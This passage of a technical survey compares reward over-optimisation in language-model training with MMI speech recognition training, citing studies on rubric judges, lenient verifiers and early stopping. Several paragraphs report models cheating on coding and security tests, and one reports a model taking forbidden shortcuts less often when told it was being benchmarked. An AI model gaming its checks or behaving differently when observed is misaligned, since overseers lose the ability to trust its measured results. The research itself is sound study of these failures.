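In many newer experiments, the reward comes from an automatic grader. For open questions, this is often a language model, called a judge, that checks each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. Here too, the proxy score can keep rising while the gold score falls. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions improved on a separate set of hard health questions until about step 240, when its gold score reached 31.2%. Between steps 400 and 600, the gold score averaged 28.2%, while the proxy score continued rising to 72%. With science questions, the gold score peaked at 67.5% and later averaged 50.4%.

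*MetaRubric* (2026) found that the judge sometimes gave credit for information that was entirely missing from an answer, which helps explain why the training reward rose while a panel of evaluators gave lower scores. Relying less on the judge can therefore help. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) used an independent check to decide how much each of the judge's scores should influence training. The final proxy score was lower than with ordinary training (0.549 compared with 0.564), but an independent judge's score was higher (0.317 compared with 0.271).

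The experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) is the most like Wegmann's, because an exact program could score every answer. The paper trained the same policy, which started with a true score of 0.731, for 150 steps against either the exact program or verifiers that were too lenient.

| Verifier used in training | Its own final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 |
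| Generous, "sufficiency" version | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Generous, recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |

Under the recall-only verifier, the policy's answers came to contain more citations, an average of 7.4 instead of 6.1. Like that verifier's score, the approximate MMI criterion can't be lower than its exact counterpart, apart from the effect of phone marks. The exact verifier's figure is an average of only two runs, which scored 0.838 and 0.905, but both are well above the starting score.

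Programming tasks allow cruder methods of cheating, because the grader is often a set of tests in a computer environment that the model can explore. *ImpossibleBench* (October 2025) is a benchmark of tasks that nobody can solve honestly, so every pass is a cheat. It reports that leading models passed often, and stronger models generally more often. In *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), Kouremetis audited 22 models on security tasks. Without any instruction not to cheat, they passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. The stricter of two such instructions lowered the models' measured tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%.

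Some models now cheat far less than others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the testing firm Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios in December 2026 and found cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates are hard to compare, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling exploitation of a learned reward, exploitation of visible tests and tampering with the environment. The distinction between overfitting and objective mismatch also applies here. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not necessarily show cheating, since the model may have written an honest solution that happens to fit only the visible cases.

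Developers can also protect the grader. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each submitted program in a separate environment, removing traces of the reference solution beforehand, and using another model to look for cheating. A submission that cheated successfully got no reward. These measures make the proxy harder to exploit, but the model that looks for cheating can also be wrong.

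### When stopping is provably safe

Stopping early provably avoids the fall under some conditions. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied small simulated worlds with finitely many states and actions. They represent a policy as a vector η that lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If R lists the reward for each action in each state, the policy's expected total reward is η · R. The proxy and true rewards are then vectors in the same space, with an angle θ between them.

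The possible vectors η fill a solid with flat faces. Training first moves η straight in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward as long as θ is below 90°. When η reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

Suppose training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. The true reward can be falling only if φ + θ is more than 90°. The proxy rises by ‖R‖ · cos φ per unit of distance, so it is safe to go on while

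proxy gain per unit of distance ≥ ‖R‖ · sin θ

If θ is at most 30°, training should stop when the proxy is rising at less than half its greatest possible rate. If θ is at most 10°, the threshold is 17% of that rate.

This rule prevented the fall in every run, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle θ could be falling. It also offers no guarantee if the real angle is larger than the assumed one. The angle can't be determined from the proxy's curve alone, so somebody has to evaluate the true reward or have other grounds for trusting the proxy.

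A single angle for the whole space may also be too coarse a measure for language models. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best answers, because optimisation ends up there. Stored lattices have a similar weakness, because the few rival transcriptions they omit may be the ones that score highest after training.

### Good predictions and poor control

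The term "objective mismatch" comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this involves two separate goals. Training makes the predictions as likely as possible,

maximise Σ log p(next state | state, action)

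while the planner looks for actions with a high reward, which plays no part in training the model.

One of their tasks was to balance a pole on a moving cart. For models trained on data from the whole range of positions and speeds, control was best at a very different point in training from the point where prediction error on held-out data was lowest. Control eventually got worse while that error was still slowly falling, whereas ordinary overfitting of the predictions would have raised the error.

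They then searched for a model that predicted well but led to poor control. By changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, they reduced the reward from 176 to 98 while slightly raising the likelihood on held-out data. This shows that such models exist close to good ones, but not that ordinary training would produce them.

Likelihood gives weight to every movement in the data, including many that a competent controller never makes. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data near the best path, which helped when data were scarce but requires knowing the best path first. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a 2025 dissertation, describes the mismatch between likelihood and control performance as often acceptable in a single fixed task but critical when the environment changes.

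Maximum likelihood training of speech recognisers has a similar problem. It models all the sounds without regard to which distinctions matter for identifying the words. MMI was meant to correct that mismatch, but the use of stored lattices introduced another.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) proposed a single objective for both the predictive model and the policy. The objective is a lower bound on the expected reward, so raising it raises the guaranteed minimum of that reward. Baum-Welch relies on a bound of this kind, but MMI training over stored lattices has none.

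### How far the comparison with MMI goes

In both MMI and reward-model training, the starting model largely determines where the proxy is accurate, because the seed model is used to build the lattices and the starting policy generates the answers that people compare. The proxy is useful early in training, while the model is still close to its starting point, but stops being useful once training has moved the model too far away.

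The curves are similar but don't have the same shape. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so we can try their reinforcement learning formula on Wegmann's fixed-lattice run with iterations in place of d. If we choose α and β to match the largest improvement, 6.1 points, and the return to the seed's error rate at about iteration 62, the formula puts the best result at iteration 23, when it actually came at iteration 14. At iteration 100 the formula predicts an error rate 13 points above the seed's, but the real difference was 24.5 points, so it would predict the later iterations poorly.

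Refreshing the proxy helped in both fields, but under different conditions. Wegmann kept training the same model with new lattices and it did not collapse, whereas Wolf and colleagues found that continuing with the same policy was the worst choice. One likely reason is that Wegmann refreshed the lattices before every iteration, while each of Wolf's rounds had 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, long enough to ruin the policy before the next reward model.

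Their success with pooled comparisons also suggests an experiment for speech. Wegmann discarded the old lattices. Merging each new lattice with the earlier ones would require more computing, but it would keep competing transcriptions in the denominator after training had removed them from the new lattices.

Penalties had less consistent effects. The reinforcement learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues used, PPO, keeps each new policy close to a recent one, much as the constant D does in extended Baum-Welch. They had the impression that this reduced over-optimisation more than an explicit penalty did, but could not explain why. In Wegmann's runs, smaller steps only delayed the damage. For Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty on divergence from the initial policy worked like early stopping, whereas minimum phone error training failed without I-smoothing and succeeded with it. This difference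 may be partly because I-smoothing restrains Gaussians with little data more than the others, while the KL penalty applies to the policy's divergence as a whole.

Adding data also has different effects in the two cases. More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the true objective. More speech gives a recogniser's parameters more examples to fit, but it does not add the missing competing word sequences to the lattices of the existing recordings.

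The main advantage of speech recognition is that engineers know the exact MMI criterion and can closely approximate it by generating new lattices, if they accept the extra computation. Open-ended answers have no formula to recompute, so somebody has to collect new judgements. In speech recognition, engineers could also compare the gradient over stored lattices with the gradient over fresh ones. If the two pointed more than 90° apart, a small step along the stored-lattice gradient would lower the criterion over the fresh lattices. This test would not detect a difference between the MMI criterion and the word error rate.

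Transcripts also make the final measurement easier, because counting wrong words doesn't require an opinion about quality. Researchers who train with rubrics often have to rely on other judges, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires three leading models from different families to agree on every criterion. Such a panel can reveal that the training judge is weak, but not that the rubric is bad, because the panel uses the same rubric.

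MMI training changes the means and variances of a hidden Markov model, and the recogniser cannot read the transcripts or alter the scoring program. Agents can sometimes do both. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long people need for it, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

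Measuring an agent can also change its behaviour, a problem that does not arise when an engineer decodes held-out speech. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and calls it tentative. With one added line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. METR likewise warns that fewer visible faults in future models could mean that the models have learned to avoid detection.

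Some practical lessons carry over from speech. One is to score the current model's free output with a measure that training doesn't use, as a full decode does for speech. A gap between that measure and the proxy is a warning, but not a signal to stop at once. In *Rubric Dropout* the gap was already 29 points when the gold score peaked, and Wegmann's full decode was worse than the stored lattices while test error was still falling. Another lesson is to refresh the proxy before the model has changed much, because a damaged policy may not recover. The number of safe iterations does not carry over, even from one recogniser to another. The confidence that a refreshed proxy will be close to exact does not carry over either, because in speech it comes from having the correct transcription and a formula for everything that competes with it.
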